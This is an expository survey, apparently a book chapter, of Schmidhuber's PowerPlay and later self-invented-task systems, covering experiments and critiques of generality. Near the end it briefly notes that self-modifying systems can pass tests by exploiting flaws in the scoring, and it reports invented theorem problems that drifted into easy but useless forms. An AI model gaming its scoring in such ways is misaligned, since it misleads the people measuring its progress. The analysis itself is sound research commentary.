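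A cruder version gives every task its own subprogram, which runs whenever the solver reads that task's number. The subprogram can call older code but cannot alter it, so old skills are completely safe. The system runs the new subprogram until it stops with an output that no earlier task produced, and makes that output the goal of the new task. However, the solver cannot do a new task with old code alone, because each new task's number first calls a new subprogram.

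### Replaying the past

Retesting works well in a simulation that the system can reset. In the real world, someone may have moved the red block since the robot learned to touch it. If the changed solver now misses the block, the test can't distinguish between a solver that has lost the skill and a world that has changed.

Schmidhuber's answer is to test the solver on the recorded trace. The system gives the solver the same inputs as in the original attempt and checks that it produces the same actions. This often takes fewer resources than a real attempt, because the robot doesn't have to move. Reaching the same goal in a changed world counts as a different task, even if the only change is some noise in the camera image.

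This test shows that the solver can reproduce its recorded actions, but not that those actions still work. If the block has moved permanently, the solver must still be able to reach for its old position. The test can also reject a real improvement. If the changed solver reaches the block by a shorter route, its actions no longer match the trace, and the recorded inputs don't include what the robot would have seen along the new route. Even if the robot tried the new route and it was faster, the system could not in general determine whether this was luck.

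Schmidhuber later used traces for training as well, in *One Big Net For Everything* (2018). A copy of a neural network first learns a new skill by trial and error, and may forget old skills in the process. The original network then learns to reproduce the traces of the new skill and of all the old skills worth keeping. It does so by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which gradually adjusts the connections to reduce errors. This step requires no further interaction with the world and no search for a change that happens to preserve old skills. But training on old traces does not by itself guarantee that every old skill survives.

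### How the system shares out its search time

PowerPlay can use many search methods. The one Schmidhuber describes in most detail is based on the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), the extension of universal search that he also suggested for the Gödel machine.

The PowerPlay version works in phases, as the Gödel machine's proof searcher does, and a program must finish all three of its jobs within its share of a phase's steps. In the example above, the 13-bit program finishes in phase 24, when its share is 2^24 / 2^13 = 2,048 steps. The 10-bit program would not finish until phase 26, when its share is 65,536 steps.

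After each failed test, the system undoes everything the program changed. When a program succeeds, the system stores it in read-only memory with its task, its solver and any trace. It can also raise the probabilities of successful programs, on the assumption that later successful programs will resemble them.

With the freezing method, the system splits its time evenly between extending the current solver and trying fresh code, as OOPS does. Fresh code can call the old solver but has to pass a test on all the old tasks as well as the new one.

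Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is over a billion for 30 disks. OOPS searches for a program that generates the moves, so the solution can be short even when the list of moves is very long.

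After a week on an ordinary computer, OOPS had not solved the Hanoi puzzle for more than three disks. Schmidhuber then had it start with the easier problem of writing a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. OOPS solved this for every length up to 30 in about seven hours. Within about three more days, it found a program of ten instructions that solves the Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks.

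The first three instructions of the Hanoi program raised the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier solution. Both programs work by calling themselves on a smaller version of the problem, so they have several instructions in common. Schmidhuber estimates that raising these probabilities made the search about 1,000 times faster. He had also helped the system substantially, for instance by making instructions useful for the puzzle more likely from the start.

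The experiment shows how much an easier task can help with a harder one, but Schmidhuber had to choose the easier task himself because OOPS does not invent preparatory tasks. A badly chosen series of tasks can take longer than solving the final task directly. PowerPlay invents its own tasks, though its acceptance test doesn't favour those that would prepare it for a particular goal.

Schmidhuber thought the existing OOPS program would need only a few changes to run PowerPlay. In *First Experiments with PowerPlay* (2012), Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber instead used neural networks with a simpler form of universal search. They gave compression tasks the one-bit code 0, so in phase 10 the compression candidate gets 2^10 / 2 = 512 steps. Roughly half of the search time therefore goes to simplifying the solver, and the rest to inventing new tasks.

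Schmidhuber also describes a version that uses evolutionary search. It generates random variations of tasks and network connections, applies the same acceptance test, and uses the results to guide later variations. This version may be easier to program, but he considers it less general.

### Variant II: putting a price on skills

Variant I rejects any change that makes an old task exceed its time limit by even one step, even if the change teaches the solver ten new skills. Schmidhuber suggests several ways to relax this rule. For instance, the system could let some of its own old tasks slow down as long as the total time for all of them doesn't increase. If two tasks take 40 and 60 steps, a change to 50 and 45 would be acceptable because the total falls from 100 to 95.

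Variant II goes further and allows the system to forget a skill if it gains enough elsewhere. It removes the time and size limits from individual tasks and calculates a single cost for the solver. Schmidhuber gives this example of a cost function:

Cost = L(s) + α × Σ [ t′(T) − r(T) ]

Here L(s) is the size of solver s, and the sum covers every task so far, including the new one. For each task T, t′(T) is the time the solver takes, or a fixed maximum if it fails. The solver earns the reward r(T) if it solves the task and nothing if it fails. The weight α determines how much a step of running time counts compared with a unit of size.

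The system calculates the cost of the current solver and of the changed one on the same list of tasks. It accepts the change if it lowers the cost by more than a threshold, ε. The reward for solving a new self-invented task should exceed the maximum time, so that every solved task lowers the cost.

Let α be 1, the maximum time 100 steps and the reward 120. The current solver has 500 parts and can do two tasks, in 40 and 60 steps, but fails a new third task. Here is how it compares with two changed solvers, each with 510 parts:

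| Solver | Size | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current solver | 500 | 40 − 120 = −80 | 60 − 120 = −60 | 100 | 460 |
| Adds task 3 | 510 | 40 − 120 = −80 | 60 − 120 = −60 | 70 − 120 = −50 | 320 |
| Adds task 3 but forgets task 1 | 510 | 100 | 60 − 120 = −60 | 10 − 120 = −110 | 440 |

The solver that adds task 3 and keeps the others saves 140. The forgetful solver replaces a skill that took 40 steps with one that takes 10, which saves 30 steps but adds 10 parts. Its net saving is only 20, but the system will still accept it if ε is below 20.

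The system also does not compare the two changed solvers with each other. If the search first finds the solver that has forgotten task 1, the next change starts from that solver. Task 1 stays on the list, so relearning it later would lower the cost again.

The system cannot go on swapping skills like this forever. With these numbers, each additional solved task lowers the cost by 220 minus the steps it takes, because the solver gains a reward of 120 and avoids a penalty of 100. Every accepted change must therefore increase the following score by more than ε:

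220 × number of tasks solved − total steps on those tasks − size of the solver

The current solver scores 440 − 100 − 500 = −160, and the forgetful solver scores 440 − 70 − 510 = −140. If the number of solved tasks stayed the same, the score could rise only by cutting time or size, neither of which can fall below zero. Since ε is 11, every 20 accepted changes must raise the score by more than 220. In the long run, the solver must therefore gain at least one task per 20 changes on average, although it may lose particular skills.

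Schmidhuber also suggests calculating the value of each component from the tasks that depend on it, so that the system is less likely to forget valuable components. The formula above gives the same reward for every self-invented skill, whether it is a pointless movement or the basis for many later skills.

### Adding tasks from outside

A person can specify a task at some turn of the loop instead of letting the system invent one. Schmidhuber suggests doing this regularly to steer the system in a useful direction. The code the system learns for an outside task makes related tasks easier to find, so even a few such tasks can influence what it invents later.

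Variant I has to solve a very hard outside task before it can move on, so the task could hold up the system indefinitely. Variant II could move on without solving the task if it reduced the cost of other tasks enough, but the unsolved task would remain on the list and keep adding to the cost.

Variant II also allows people to set the reward for outside tasks. Suppose task 1 in the example came from a person and had a reward of 1,000. The current solver's cost would be 500 − 960 − 60 + 100 = −420, while the forgetful solver's would still be 440, so the system would reject the forgetful solver. A high reward therefore makes a skill hard to displace but doesn't guarantee that the system will keep it.

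Another option is to copy the solver and search for a way to adapt the copy to the outside task. The copy can forget everything else, and the original stays unchanged. This may be much faster than starting from scratch if the self-invented skills are relevant. Schmidhuber accepts that they may be irrelevant and could even slow down the search.

The system can also treat its own search for the next task and solver as an outside task. It would give the current solver a description of what the next pair must achieve, and the solver would propose a pair, perhaps with a proof that it is valid. The acceptance test would still check the proposal, so a poor one would only waste time. A better solver could therefore speed up its own further improvement, even though it cannot rewrite the loop that tests it.

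### Accepting some risk

In a noisy world, a solver may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Schmidhuber suggests a probabilistic version that estimates the costs in Variant II from a fixed number of real attempts. This is less rigid than replaying traces, but it assumes attempts are repeatable enough for a small sample to be informative.

Another version accepts a new skill if the chance of forgetting any old one is below some threshold. A low threshold can still allow a lot of forgetting over time. If every change has an independent 1% chance of destroying an old skill, the chance that 100 changes destroy none is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To keep the total risk over 100 changes below 1%, the system could limit each change to a risk of 0.01%, but it would need far more evidence to show that a change was that safe.

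### The comparison with Gödel's axioms

Schmidhuber compares PowerPlay to adding an unprovable statement to a formal system. In this analogy, the solver's software is a procedure for proving theorems, and solving a task corresponds to proving a theorem. Each accepted change lets the procedure prove a new theorem and still prove the old ones within their time limits.

The comparison to adding axioms fits some versions of PowerPlay better than others. Old theorems survive a new axiom because their proofs remain valid, but changing a solver can easily destroy an old skill, which is why PowerPlay needs a correctness demonstration. The freezing method comes closest to adding axioms because it leaves old solutions intact.

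Gödel's statement has no proof in the old system, however long anyone searches, but a PowerPlay task may be beyond the old solver only because the solver is too slow. If the task needs 101 steps and the limit is 100, a small speed-up makes it solvable within the limit without giving the solver any new ability in principle.

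## What the PowerPlay experiments found

Srivastava and colleagues ran PowerPlay on two small neural networks in 2012. One network labelled points in a square, and the other moved a window around a photograph. An early account, *Continually adding self-invented problems to the repertoire* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and colleagues, 2012), appeared at a conference in San Diego, and the journal *Neural Networks* published a longer version in 2013.

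The longer paper presents the experiments as examples of Variant II, which can trade an old skill for a gain elsewhere, but both experiments rejected any change that lost an old skill.

### Labelling points in a square

The first network takes the two coordinates of a point in a square and labels the point 0 or 1. The boundary between the two labels can have any shape at the start.

Each candidate is a string of bits. If the first bit is 0, the task is to compress the network by shrinking its weights (the strengths of its connections), on the assumption that a network with smaller weights is simpler. If the first bit is 1, the remaining bits are a binary number that picks a point from a fixed pseudo-random list, so 1 followed by 111 picks the seventh point. The task is to give that point the opposite of its current label, which the current network is certain to fail to do.

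Because compression needs only one bit, it gets about half of the search time, and all the possible points share the other half.

To learn a new point, the network trains by gradient descent on that point and all the old ones. Passing one point forwards or backwards through the network counts as one step, so a round of training on nine old points and one new one takes 20 steps. The seventh point on the list, which has a 4-bit code, gets 16 steps in phase 8, too few for one round, and 32 in phase 9. The system accepts the first candidate that gets every label right and either adds a new point or makes the network substantially simpler.

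The first compressions straighten the boundary, and for a while the network can fit new points with a straight line. After a few tasks the boundary begins to bend, and it bends more as points accumulate. Some sets of labels make this unavoidable. For example, no straight line can separate the labels if two opposite corners of the square are labeled 0 and the other two are labeled 1.

Srivastava and colleagues call the change from straight to curved boundaries a new developmental stage. This order emerged without being programmed, because the system always accepted the first valid task its search found. But the labels have no meaning outside the experiment. Each one is the opposite of what the network gave before, so points the system hasn't trained on have no correct labels that could be used to measure the network's accuracy.

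### A network that decides when to stop

The second experiment used a recurrent network, whose connections can form loops and carry information from one step to the next. The network was also self-delimiting, a type Schmidhuber designed so that universal search could work on neural networks. Universal search was made for programs that determine their own length as they run. In a self-delimiting network, the program consists of the connections that carry signals before the halt neuron becomes active, so the network determines both how long it runs and how much of itself it uses.

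The network in the experiment had 80 main neurons in 20 groups of four. At each step, at most one neuron in each group could become active, and only active neurons passed on signals. The active neurons at one step therefore influenced which parts of the network were used in the next, so the network could use different connections for different tasks.

The network received input from a window of 81 × 81 pixels on a photograph of the city of Lugano. The input consisted of 25 numbers, each the average brightness of one region of the window. The regions were as small as 3 × 3 pixels in the centre and larger towards the edges, so the input was most detailed in the middle.

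Eight output neurons moved the window. Four set the direction, and if none of these was active enough, the window stayed still. The other four set the distance, which could be 3, 9, 27 or 81 pixels, or 1 pixel if none was active enough.

### How the network gained a skill

A new task began with a few numbers between 0 and 1, encoded in the candidate's bits. The network received these numbers throughout the attempt, along with the view through the window. The system first ran the current network on the task. If the network halted within a certain time, the system counted the task as already solvable and moved on.

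If the network didn't halt, the system changed between one and fifteen of its weights at random and tried again. Once a changed network halted, the system read the activity of three "internal state" neurons and made that result the goal of the new task. The changed network also had to halt with the right internal state on every task in the repertoire. Otherwise the system went back to the current network and tried another random change, until the candidate's time ran out.

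The goal was therefore whatever state the changed network happened to reach. No task was to find a building or the edge of the lake, and the window's movements mattered only as steps towards the final state. The check on the old network was also fairly loose, because the system set its time limit at random between zero and half of the candidate's time. A network that would have halted slightly later could count as unable to do the task.

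For compression tasks, the system tracked the sum of the squared weights and the total number of times the old tasks used connections. A change had to reduce one without increasing the other, and a reduction in the sum had to be at least 0.1%. If the squared weights added up to 500 and the old tasks used connections 10,000 times, a change to 499 and 10,000 would pass, but a change to 480 and 10,001 would fail.

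### Results of an eight-hour run

In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the system learned 340 tasks. Of these, 67 were new skills, about one every seven minutes, each taking up to 27 steps. The other 273 were compressions, about four for every new skill.

The acceptance test guaranteed that the network would forget none of its skills, since the photograph never changed and the system could repeat old tasks under identical conditions. The run did show that random changes to a small network could pass this strict test 67 times within a working day.

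Srivastava and colleagues also plot the connection use of each of the first five skills, and it tends to fall over the run. It occasionally rises for one skill, because a compression only has to avoid raising the total for all skills together.

The network also moved the window less often when it repeated old tasks. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that it was building internal representations of its environment and so needed fewer interactions with it. A simpler possible explanation is that compression removed unnecessary movements, since an old task required only the right final state. A network that reached that state without using input from the photograph would also pass, and would probably need less computation.

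The network had 1,120 connections and typically used about 600 of them for a task, but learning a new skill changed only 2.9 weights on average. If the system was equally likely to try changing any number of weights from one to fifteen, the average attempt changed eight, far more than the average successful attempt.

Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to PowerPlay's bias towards changes that need little retesting. But small changes would also have an advantage if every test took the same time. Suppose each changed weight has an independent 10% chance of ruining an old skill. A change to three weights would then leave all the old skills intact 73% of the time, and a change to fifteen weights only 21%. We can't tell from the average of 2.9 how much each effect contributed.

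The paper also describes the network as dividing itself into modules. By the time it had learned 227 tasks, 50 of them new skills, every skill used the 110 connections that lead out of the input neurons. Many other connections served only some skills. The degree of separation between modules depended on the network's settings and the environment.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that, with such modules, the time to find a new skill need not grow in proportion to the repertoire, but they don't plot search times. By their counts, the share of learned tasks that were new skills fell from 22% of the first 227 (50 tasks) to 15% of the last 113 (17 tasks). New skills may have become harder to find, compressions may have become easier, or the drop may be due to chance.

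All the plots come from this one run. Srivastava and colleagues write that many other runs gave consistent results, but they don't report how many there were or how much the results varied. They also didn't compare PowerPlay with a baseline, such as the same network without compression tasks, or one that learned a list of tasks chosen by a person. The run shows that PowerPlay works as designed on a small network, but not that it works better than a simpler method.

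### The promised transfer test

Neither experiment included a task from outside the system. Srivastava and colleagues planned to test whether a system that had run PowerPlay for a while would learn many user-provided tasks faster than one that had not. They were thinking of babies, who seem to teach themselves many skills that later help them learn from others. They also wanted to find out when to expect this benefit.

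The question mattered to one of the European Union projects that funded the work. *The IM-CLeVeR Project* describes the project's aim as building robots that learn skills out of curiosity and reuse them for several complex tasks that people assign.

No published experiment appears to have run the test with PowerPlay. Schmidhuber returned to the design in *One Big Net For Everything* (2018), which reports no new experiments and refers to the earlier work for implementations. But it describes a procedure that could have served as the test. For each new task, the system spends equal time training a copy of the network that already has skills and a copy of the original, untrained network. The untrained copy is a safeguard in case old skills interfere with learning the new task. Counting how often each copy does better, after a period of self-invented tasks, would show whether those tasks had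 helped.

Schmidhuber's group moved on to robots, but used methods closer to his earlier work on curiosity. Frank, Leitner and colleagues (2014) put a curious learner in control of the iCub, a humanoid robot, in *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids*. They note that experiments on artificial curiosity had mostly used toy problems, such as a simulated maze. Kompella, Stollenga and colleagues describe a robot that acquires, stores and reuses skills in *Continual Curiosity-Driven Skill Acquisition from High-Dimensional Video Inputs for Humanoid Robots*. Unlike PowerPlay, this robot earns reward for improving its model of the world.

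Outside the group, PtrMan's hobby project *AGI-X0* on GitHub lists both PowerPlay and self-delimiting networks as implemented, but its page gives no results.

In October 2026, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues came closest to running the missing test, though with a very different kind of system. In *Is this machine playing?*, they gave an AI coding assistant control of a body on a simulated island. The assistant's instructions described it as curious and easily bored but set no task. It could climb hills and carry, stack or throw objects, and it kept notes in text files. The island was reset every hour, but the notes remained.

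After 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave 13 of these agents four goals, with an hour for each. They compared these 13 with another 13 agents that used the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, but had never been on the island.

| Goal | Agents with 30 hours on the island | Agents with no experience of it |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
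| Put objects on the island's highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the highest point from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores overall, but two agents reached only four blocks | Similar scores overall, and every tower was taller than four blocks |

The benefit came from the notes, since the underlying model did not change. One agent had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produces extra blocks. When Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this from its notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other goals stayed the same.

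This is good evidence that free exploration can help with later tasks in the same world, but weaker evidence that play is the best preparation, because no group spent the 30 hours practising tasks set by a person. The goals also resembled things the agents often did unprompted, such as stacking and throwing blocks. Cloos and colleagues cite PowerPlay as related work but did not use it. Their agents started with what a large language model learns in training, whereas PowerPlay is meant to train a solver from scratch.

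The agents also had no acceptance test for their notes. One agent wrongly noted that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It was among the worst tower builders in its group, and its score on the tallest tower rose when the researchers deleted the note. PowerPlay would have rejected a change like this if it had made the agent fail at a tower already in its repertoire. If the agent had never built a tower, PowerPlay could have accepted the change.

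## Whether solving more invented problems makes a more general solver

Under PowerPlay's strict rule, every accepted change adds to the list of tasks the solver can do. The full title of Schmidhuber's paper calls the solver "increasingly general," but generality depends mostly on tasks outside that list, which the acceptance test doesn't cover.

A solver can even become less general as its repertoire grows. Suppose it has a routine for adding any two whole numbers below 256, and its repertoire contains eight particular sums. A candidate program deletes the routine, stores the eight answers and adds a solution to one unrelated task. The changed solver passes the test, although it can now do only eight sums instead of 65,536.

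### A solver that only memorises

A solver can also pass the test for ever without generalising. Suppose each task is to answer a 20-bit string with 0 or 1. The solver keeps a table of exceptions and answers 1 to any string in the table and 0 to any other.

In each round, the system picks a random string that isn't in the table and invents the task of answering it with 1. The current solver fails because it answers 0. The system adds the string to the table, and the changed solver succeeds. The old entries don't change, so the solver can still do all its old tasks.

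Suppose someone uses this solver to tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s. Exactly half of all 20-bit strings do, so a solver with an empty table is correct half the time. Each new entry is as likely to make a correct answer wrong as to make a wrong answer correct. After 1,000 rounds the solver has learned 1,000 tasks, and it is still correct about half the time.

There are only about a million 20-bit strings, but with strings of any length and unlimited memory the process never ends. The tasks must not include a size limit, since the limit on the first task would cap the table. Variant II, which penalizes the solver's size, would accept these changes too. With the figures used earlier, an entry that adds 21 parts and takes 20 steps to look up would reduce the cost function by 220 − 20 − 21 = 179, far above the threshold of 11.

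According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the tasks a model generates for itself must be solvable, matched to its current ability, and diverse. PowerPlay's test doesn't ensure diversity, which is why the table can pass it.

Schmidhuber himself asks what prevents PowerPlay from "inventing trivial tasks forever" by giving each one an unused part of the solver. He answers that storage runs out, that reusing old code is often quicker than writing new code, and that a bias towards compression offsets the bias towards novelty.

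### What happens when storage runs out

Once its storage is full, a solver can take on a new task only by making room. Schmidhuber expects the system to do this by compressing old solutions, so that one short piece of code solves several tasks.

This assumes that the limit is low enough to matter. It probably was for the network of 1,120 connections in the 2012 experiments, but an ordinary computer has far more room. A gigabyte can hold 125 million table entries of 64 bits each. Filling it would take about four years at one entry per second, or about 1,700 years at the 2012 pace of one new skill every seven minutes.

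This also works only if the old tasks have something in common. If the system picked its strings at random, a better storage format might save some space once, but there would be no further pattern to exploit. The table would fill up, and the solver would be no more general than before.

PowerPlay's search favours tasks with short descriptions, so it might instead take the strings in numerical order. After 1,000 rounds it could then replace the whole table with the rule "answer 1 to every number below 1,000". This rule does compress the table, but its pattern comes from the order of the search, and it is no better than the table at recognising strings with an odd number of 1s.

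Schmidhuber also allows for systems whose programs can acquire more memory as they run. This first reply does not apply to a system that can always do so.

### Whether reuse is quicker

Schmidhuber expects generalisation to start long before storage runs out, even in a system whose storage can grow without limit, because a task the solver can do partly with old code will often be easier to find than one that needs entirely new code. In his experiment with the Towers of Hanoi, for example, an earlier solution made the search about 1,000 times faster.

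But the search can also reuse the program that added the last table entry. Suppose a 5-bit program means "do that again with the next string" and takes 100 steps, including the check. Universal search needs about 2^5 × 100 = 3,200 steps to find it. The search needs about 4 million steps to find a 12-bit program that takes 1,000 steps and combines two old skills into a useful new one. So it finds the table entry first, and it can find another just as quickly in the next round.

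The reply therefore depends on the solver's architecture and on the language of the candidate programs. In a small neural network, most connections affect many inputs, so an exception for one string is hard to add without changing the response to others. A change that uses what the tasks have in common may then be the quickest to find. In a computer program with spare memory, an isolated exception is usually the easiest change. The reply also depends on the space of tasks, because old code can help only with tasks that resemble old ones.

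### Compression against novelty

Schmidhuber describes two opposing forces in PowerPlay. New tasks break the solver's current generalisations, while compression tends to improve generalisation because, by Occam's razor, simpler explanations are more likely to hold in new cases.

The principle has a good mathematical justification. Fewer than 2^50 rules are shorter than 50 bits, but there are 2^1,000 ways to label 1,000 photographs "cow" or "no cow". If a rule that short labels all 1,000 correctly, the match is almost certainly not a coincidence, and the rule will probably work on more photographs from the same source.

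The last step holds only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones. PowerPlay chooses each new task because the current solver fails at it, so a short rule that covers the whole list of tasks may describe only how the system searched.

Compression can also make a solver less general. Suppose the adding routine in the earlier example takes 220 bits and each stored sum takes 25. A table of eight sums takes 200 bits, so replacing the routine with the table makes the solver shorter, but it can then answer only those eight sums. With nine sums, the table takes 225 bits and the routine is shorter. But PowerPlay also accepts speed-ups, and looking up an answer may still be faster than working it out.

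Schmidhuber writes that the search manages the trade-off between the two forces automatically. It does so by taking the first change it finds, which isn't necessarily the one that makes the solver more general. The designer also strongly influences the balance. In the 2012 experiments, compression had a one-bit code, which gave it about half of the search time. A five-bit code would have given it about 1/32.

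If storage can grow, compression saves space that the solver doesn't need, and the table can keep growing between compressions. Schmidhuber mentions a more promising remedy in passing. The system could store everything it has observed, and its tasks could include finding a shorter description of this history. To compress it, the system would have to find patterns in data from the world, as in his theory of curiosity. The 2012 experiments did not include this.

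### Greed and noise

As Schmidhuber acknowledges, PowerPlay's greedy search can put off hard tasks. In the version based on his Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, the search restarts with the smallest time limit after every accepted task, so the time it spent on a hard task is lost, although code it has learned in the meantime may help. If a valuable skill takes a trillion steps to find, the system will learn it only in a round where it finds no acceptable task in fewer steps.

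He expects networks and other general architectures to run out of easy tasks soon, partly because their capacity is limited and partly because they generalise. Each skill they learn makes many untried tasks solvable, so those tasks no longer count as new. This is plausible for a solver that already generalises well, but it can't show that PowerPlay leads to generalisation, because it assumes it. For the solver with the table, every extra bit in the strings doubles the number of easy tasks.

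Noise can create new tasks, because a noisy copy of an old task counts as new if the solver fails at it. Srivastava and colleagues expect the solver eventually to learn to ignore the noise by finding a compact solution that covers all the noisy versions so far. This would make the solver more general, but it could instead memorise each noisy version separately.

Unlike Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress, PowerPlay's test does not rule out tasks built from random noise. A solver can pass by learning to give a specific answer to one noisy picture, and pass again by doing the same for another.

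Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They train two small neural networks from scratch. One writes short programs, and the other learns to predict their output. They first considered rewarding the program writer for output that was hard to predict, but adding random bytes is enough to make output hard to predict. They instead reward programs whose output would change the predictor in line with its recent learning. Random bytes should earn little, because whatever the predictor picks up from them doesn't build on what it learned earlier.

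### Whether invented tasks help with outside ones

Schmidhuber accepts that invented tasks can slow down work on outside ones. The mechanism that makes reuse fast can also cause this slowdown. Suppose the search builds programs from 16 instructions, each with a probability of 1/16, and the invented tasks mostly use four of them. The system then raises those four to 1/5 each, which leaves 1/60 for each of the other twelve.

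| Five-instruction solution to an outside task | Probability before | Probability after | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the four favoured instructions | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 3,125 | About 340 times faster |
| Uses only the other twelve | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 778 million | About 740 times slower |

Schmidhuber proposed an untrained copy of the solver as a safeguard. If the copy got half of the computing time, it would limit the loss to a factor of two, but it would not make the invented tasks any more useful.

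Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tested whether invented problems help a language model that proves theorems. They gave it 3,323 mathematical statements to prove in Lean and trained a second model to invent practice problems. In one version, the second model never saw the statements and was rewarded only for problems that were hard but solvable. It produced many such problems, but the first model learned to prove no more of the original statements than it did without any invented problems.

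Practice on invented problems helped when the second model saw an unsolved statement and had to invent a simpler, related one. In the full system, Self-Guided Self-Play, a third model called the Guide also scores each invented problem for relevance and clarity. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the statements with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This difference of 1.6 points is small, though it is above the 1.1 points below which they treat differences with caution.

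The Guide had a much clearer effect on the problems themselves. Without it, more than 80% of them ended up with conclusions made of several alternatives joined by "or", and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could solve more of these problems than of the ones invented under the Guide, but they helped it less with the original statements. This resembles the table example, in which the number of solved problems rises faster than the ability people care about.

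The researchers still had to decide what made a good problem. They repeatedly read the invented problems and adjusted the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes an earlier example of a system that relied on human judgment. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, modified its own problem-solving rules, but its success depended heavily on its user, who weeded out unproductive rules.

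The experiment by Cowsik and colleagues is more encouraging for PowerPlay, because their networks also start from scratch, without information about which outside tasks will matter. With more training on invented programs, the predictor got steadily better at predicting text, images and music it had never trained on, although the researchers did use some real text and DNA data to choose the training settings. Progress was much slower when they drew programs from a fixed distribution that favoured short ones.

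The program writer also produced recognisable mathematics. By round 512 it had written programs for the Fibonacci numbers, whereas a sample of 164 million programs from the fixed distribution contained none. So invented tasks can help with outside tasks when the two share some structure and the system looks for structure it can learn. The networks were small, with fewer than 25 million adjustable weights, and it isn't known whether the result holds for large ones.

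### Language models that set their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that invents programming problems for itself and learns by solving them. Each problem has a short Python program, an input and an output, one of which is missing. The model has to work out the output, find an input that produces the given output, or write the program from examples.

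The model earns a reward for inventing a problem that it can solve only some of the time. If it succeeds in two out of eight attempts, the reward is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. If it always succeeds or always fails, the reward is zero.

When the model is asked to write a program, it sees only half of the example inputs and outputs, and the program must also work on the other half. A program that just lists the examples the model saw therefore fails. PowerPlay's basic test doesn't require a solver to work on unseen examples. Adding that requirement would rule out the solver with the table, at least for tasks with more than one example.

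The two language-model systems differ from PowerPlay mainly in how they protect old skills:

| | PowerPlay | Absolute Zero | Self-Guided Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges novelty | The acceptance test: the old solver must fail and the new one succeed | The model, through its own success rate | The solver's success rate, combined with the Guide's score |
| Who checks the answer | A program that is part of the task | Python, by running the code | Lean, by checking the proof |
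| What prevents forgetting | A check that every old task still works | Some practice on stored problems, with no guarantee | Repeated practice on the original statements, with no guarantee |

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems that people had written. Training on invented problems raised the average score of a model with 7 billion weights from 40.2 to 50.4. Its programming score rose from 56.6 to 61.6. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though all the invented problems were about code. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems averaged 48.6.

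The gains varied with the starting model. A larger model of the same family, with 14 billion weights, gained 13.2 points, while a weaker one from another family gained only 3.2. A general-purpose model with 7 billion weights improved on average but dropped from 73.2 to 71.3 on one of the programming tests. PowerPlay's strict rule would have rejected that change if the problems the model could no longer solve had been in the repertoire.

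These results are good evidence that invented problems can improve performance on outside ones, but weaker evidence of how much the invention itself matters. When the researchers trained the general-purpose model only to solve problems and not to invent better ones, its average rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. Unlike a solver that PowerPlay trains from scratch, all the models had also already learned from huge amounts of human text and code, so they could generalise before they invented their first problem.

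Later work found that the gains can fade. *R-Diverse* (2026) traces this partly to invented questions that look different but need nearly the same reasoning, and to old patterns that return in later rounds. To counter this, its method stores past questions, penalizes repeating them, and measures diversity by the skills each question requires.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied which invented problems a system like Absolute Zero should accept. They trained a model to predict the output of Python programs. When they admitted only programs that ran properly and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose from 14% to about 70%. When they dropped this requirement, it fell below 1%, whichever reward they used. A strict acceptance test was therefore essential, though this one checked only that each problem had a definite answer.

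Even with the strict test, the model eventually stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the problems it invented qualified for use, mostly because they were no longer of suitable difficulty, and learning from stored problems helped only for a while. Relaxing the test made the results worse, so Pu and colleagues advise against it and suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

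## Rewriting by test results instead of proof

Several research groups have built self-improving systems that test each change without requiring a proof that it will help. Unlike the Gödel machine, these systems exist and have measurably improved their own code. But a test covers only the tasks in it, and a change can pass by luck or by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

### The success-story algorithm

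Schmidhuber worked this way in the 1990s, before he designed the Gödel machine. *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) describes a learner that is never restarted. It picks its instructions at random according to a set of probabilities, called its policy, and some of those instructions change the policy. The learner can therefore change how it learns, and also how it makes such changes.

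The success-story algorithm undoes any changes that have not led to a lasting rise in the rate of reward. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) explains that when the algorithm runs can depend on the learner's policy. Whenever the learner changes its policy, it saves the old values so that the algorithm can restore them. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* describes storing them on a stack, a list from which a program takes the latest entry first.

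Let R(t) be the total reward up to the present step t, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be the times of the changes that have survived so far. *A Comprehensive Overview and Survey of Recent Advances in Meta-Learning* (2020) writes out the rule like this:

R(t) / t < [R(t) − R(c₁)] / (t − c₁) < [R(t) − R(c₂)] / (t − c₂) < …

Each fraction is the average reward per step from some moment until now. The average since the first change must be higher than the average over the whole life, the average since the second change must be higher still, and so on. If any average is not higher than the one before it, the algorithm undoes the latest change and checks again.

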